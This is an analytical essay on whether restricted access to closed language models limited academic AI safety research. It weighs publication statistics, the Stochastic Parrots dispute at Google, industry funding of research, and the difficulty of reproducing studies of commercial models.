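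According to Silva and Oduro, the number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Much of that rise could be due to greater interest after ChatGPT made language models famous in late 2022, or to better access after Meta's LLaMA models gave researchers much better weights to work with in 2023. The growth therefore does not show whether interest or access mattered more.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading developers and six prominent American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Of the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

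Academics at these universities published about twice as many safety papers as the companies that owned the leading models. They also published more about generative AI in general. After adjusting for the number of authors from each institution, Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. Other researchers cited the companies' work far more, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. This could reflect the companies' better access to models, but it could also reflect their fame, or that many of their papers introduced methods used in well-known products.

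The sample includes some of the world's richest universities and does not show which models each paper studied. Llama's popularity in Hao and colleagues' data suggests that many academics relied on open models, but those data cover all foundation-model research, not just safety research.

The claim that restricted access led academics to produce fewer risk studies remains unproven for GPT-3, and the number of academic safety papers in later years shows that the restrictions did not drive universities out of the subject. The claim is much stronger for PaLM and Gopher. Even the well-connected Stanford team could not test either model, so there can have been very few independent experiments on their risks.

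### The kinds of studies

There is better evidence that access influenced what academics studied. They mostly tested GPT-3 by analyzing its output, whereas they could search GPT-2 and OPT for the internal causes of a behavior. Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* says that its choice of measurements largely reflected what was feasible with the access and information the researchers had. For example, few developers had released their training data, so the researchers could not check whether most of the models had seen the test questions during training, which can inflate scores through memorization.

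Shevlane had suggested that developers run tests for outsiders. Liang and colleagues pointed out that this would work for a fixed set of questions but not for a study in which each experiment depends on the one before.

Safety research since then has relied heavily on methods that an ordinary API does not support. Silva and Oduro found that 38% of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 analyzed a model's internals. Some of the researchers worked for companies and could study their employers' models, but academics needed open weights or a company's cooperation.

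Over these years, the field's focus moved from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. If lack of access to weights had been the main limit on research into model internals, that research would probably have become a larger share of the field's work as better open models appeared. Researchers still could not check whether results from open models held for the largest closed ones.

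#### Whether small models were enough

Researchers could have studied some risks on a small model. In the Stanford tests, average bias and toxicity in the models' ordinary output were low and differed little between models. A group interested only in those averages could have saved money by testing a smaller model. OpenAI charged $169 for the tests on its 350-million-parameter model and $8,440 for the same tests on the largest GPT-3. This reasoning does not extend to rare or deliberately provoked behavior, which can differ greatly between models with similar averages.

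Liang and colleagues expected researchers to start with small models. They suggested that early results from a small model would strengthen an application for access to a larger one, and that in a few cases the only remaining step might be to rerun the same test on a more powerful model. This is a sensible way to work, but it assumes that the researcher will eventually get access to the larger model, as Lin and colleagues did when they tested truthfulness.

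How a model was trained mattered as well as its size. In the Stanford study, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did best for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic's model was among the top three on each, although it had only a tenth as many parameters as Microsoft and Nvidia's. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had received extra training to follow instructions. A large open model without that training, such as OPT-175B, was therefore an imperfect substitute for them.

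#### Research on people and products

Restricted access explains less about why so few safety papers study people. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automatic measurements, while about 1% included studies of people and 0.4% included an audit. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract. None of the safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, the study's main concern. Ethics papers, many of them published at the same conferences, were about ten times as likely to include studies of people or audits. Researchers do not need a model's weights to interview people about how it affects them, so the field's habits probably matter more than access.

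Studying how products affect their users often requires information that only companies have. Strauss and colleagues point out that developers keep records of conversations, failures and complaints that outsiders rarely see. They found that papers on subjects such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion made up only 6% of the universities' output and 4% of the companies'. Adjusted for authorship, just 16 university papers and 6 company papers dealt with behavioral problems such as flattery and persuasion.

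The companies published less of this work than the universities even though they had the records, which suggests that a lack of data was not the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial incentives, since evidence of harm can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, and to a belief in some laboratories that extreme future dangers deserve more attention. The companies may also have done research that they never published, which the figures would not include.

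There is good evidence that restricted access changed the kinds of studies academics did. It limited work on the internals, training data and training methods of the largest models, and kept outsiders from learning how people used them. But it does not explain everything academics neglected, because they could have studied some of those subjects without special access.

### Independence from the companies

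In late 2020, a dispute over *Stochastic Parrots* at Google raised the question of who was free to criticize large language models. Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the company's Ethical AI team, had written the paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. According to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021), Gebru tweeted on December 2 that Google had fired her after a disagreement about the paper. She said managers had told her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names, but had not properly explained what was wrong with it.

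Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff that she had set conditions for staying, including learning who had reviewed the paper, and that the company had not agreed to them and had accepted her decision to leave. He said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, instead of the usual two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru denied that she had resigned.

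Neither side disputes that Google's managers opposed publishing the paper in that form, but they disagree about whether Gebru was fired and whether the objections were reasonable. The list of authors also shows the company's influence. Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), name seven people who had worked on the paper. The published version lists only four, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell of Google. Bender, Gebru and colleagues explain in their acknowledgments that an employer had required some authors to remove their names.

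Besiroglu and colleagues cite the case to argue that academics, especially those with tenure, are well placed to scrutinize companies' models. The case supports that view, since Bender could publish under her own name without Google's permission. But Gebru worked for Google and her difficulty was getting permission to publish, so the case is not evidence that restricted access held academics back.

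The dispute also did not keep the criticism from the public. Bender's list of press coverage, the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots*, includes articles about the paper from December 3 and 4, three months before the authors presented it at the conference. Tech Brew noted that searches for "large language models" jumped from almost nothing to their peak within a week. If a company blocked an employee's paper more quietly, the employee would get no such attention, and there is no way to count such cases.

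#### Company money in academic research

Academics can also depend on companies for money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared the technology industry's support for AI research with the tobacco industry's support for health research. Tobacco companies had funded a research council that refused proposals acknowledging that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous. The council also funded much sound science on other subjects, which the companies presented in court as proof of their social responsibility.

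Abdalla and Abdalla found that large technology companies had many opportunities for similar influence. At least two of them had been top-level sponsors of NeurIPS every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness had an organizer with a current or recent position at such a company. The exception, a workshop on AI in financial services, had four heads of AI at large banks among its organizers. Abdalla and Abdalla also cited leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

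These facts show opportunity and motive but do not measure an effect. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded studies of language models, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove companies intended to influence academics. They argue that money can bias researchers even if no one intends it to, as studies in other fields have found. The leaked instruction applied to Google's own staff, though some of them worked with academics.

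*Stochastic Parrots* is a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument. It appeared at FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing that had taken money from Google in each of the three years Abdalla and Abdalla examined. Sponsorship did not stop the conference from accepting a paper that Google had tried to keep its employees from publishing. But one well-known paper cannot show whether other researchers avoided such topics to protect their funding.

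Later figures suggest that governments fund more of this work than companies do. Of the 998 foundation-model papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, 85% had government support and 29% had company support, with some receiving both. But about 85% of all the papers they examined did not contain this information, and free API credits or temporary jobs at a company may not appear as funding. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by the five companies and six universities they studied, which is a modest sign of independence.

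#### Dependence on permission

The Stanford study illustrates how closed models can make critics depend on the companies they study. Google helped pay for it, and the commercial providers gave credits. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* says the researchers used their center's relationships with developers to get the access they needed. A less prominent university would have had more trouble doing this. The paper also acknowledges that influential tests tend to come from privileged institutions, which gives those institutions a large say in what the field considers important.

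The companies' help did not stop the team from publishing unflattering results. Microsoft and Nvidia's largest model, which the team could test only with special permission, scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% when the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding typing errors. The team also published all the models' raw answers. It is unclear whether the team would have been as willing to publish much more damaging results, or whether the developers would then have let it test the next model.

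The evidence on academic independence is mixed. Restricted access gave companies power over who could study their models, and funding gave them another possible way to influence research. But there is no direct evidence that either changed the conclusions of academic studies of risk, and the clearest case of a company interfering with a paper involved its own employees.

### Repeating the studies

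The claim that studies of closed models were harder to repeat has the strongest support. The Stanford team had to test commercial models that their owners could change at any time, and the companies differed in how well they announced new versions. The researchers recorded when they sent each question and assumed the models did not change during the study. Anyone can still check their analysis against the models' published answers, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the GPT-3 tests because the company has retired the model.

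Researchers caused some of the difficulty themselves. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of about 210 papers that had tested closed models such as ChatGPT, found that 91% reported their prompts, but only about 53% provided a working link to their code or data, and only half did both. Researchers could have fixed this without any change in companies' policies. But publishing everything does not stop a company from updating its model, which the review lists as a further obstacle.

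The NeurIPS figures on code release point to a different problem, because if industry teams publish their code less often, outsiders will have more trouble reproducing their research, including their safety research. But the sample was small and covered all kinds of machine learning, so the figures are weak evidence about studies of risk.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains how they work. It advises researchers not to choose a closed model over an open one solely for its reported performance, which outsiders cannot properly check. It notes that running an open model can take considerable computing power and expertise, but that some companies now run open models for users at low cost. Researchers who use such a service can repeat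 the work elsewhere later, because the weights stay available.

This is good advice for scientists studying language models in general, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular commercial chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Millions of people may be using that chatbot, and a repeatable study of a different model cannot show whether it is safe. Academics who studied closed products often had to accept that their results would soon be impossible to reproduce. Companies could have reduced this problem by keeping old versions available to researchers, even without releasing any weights.
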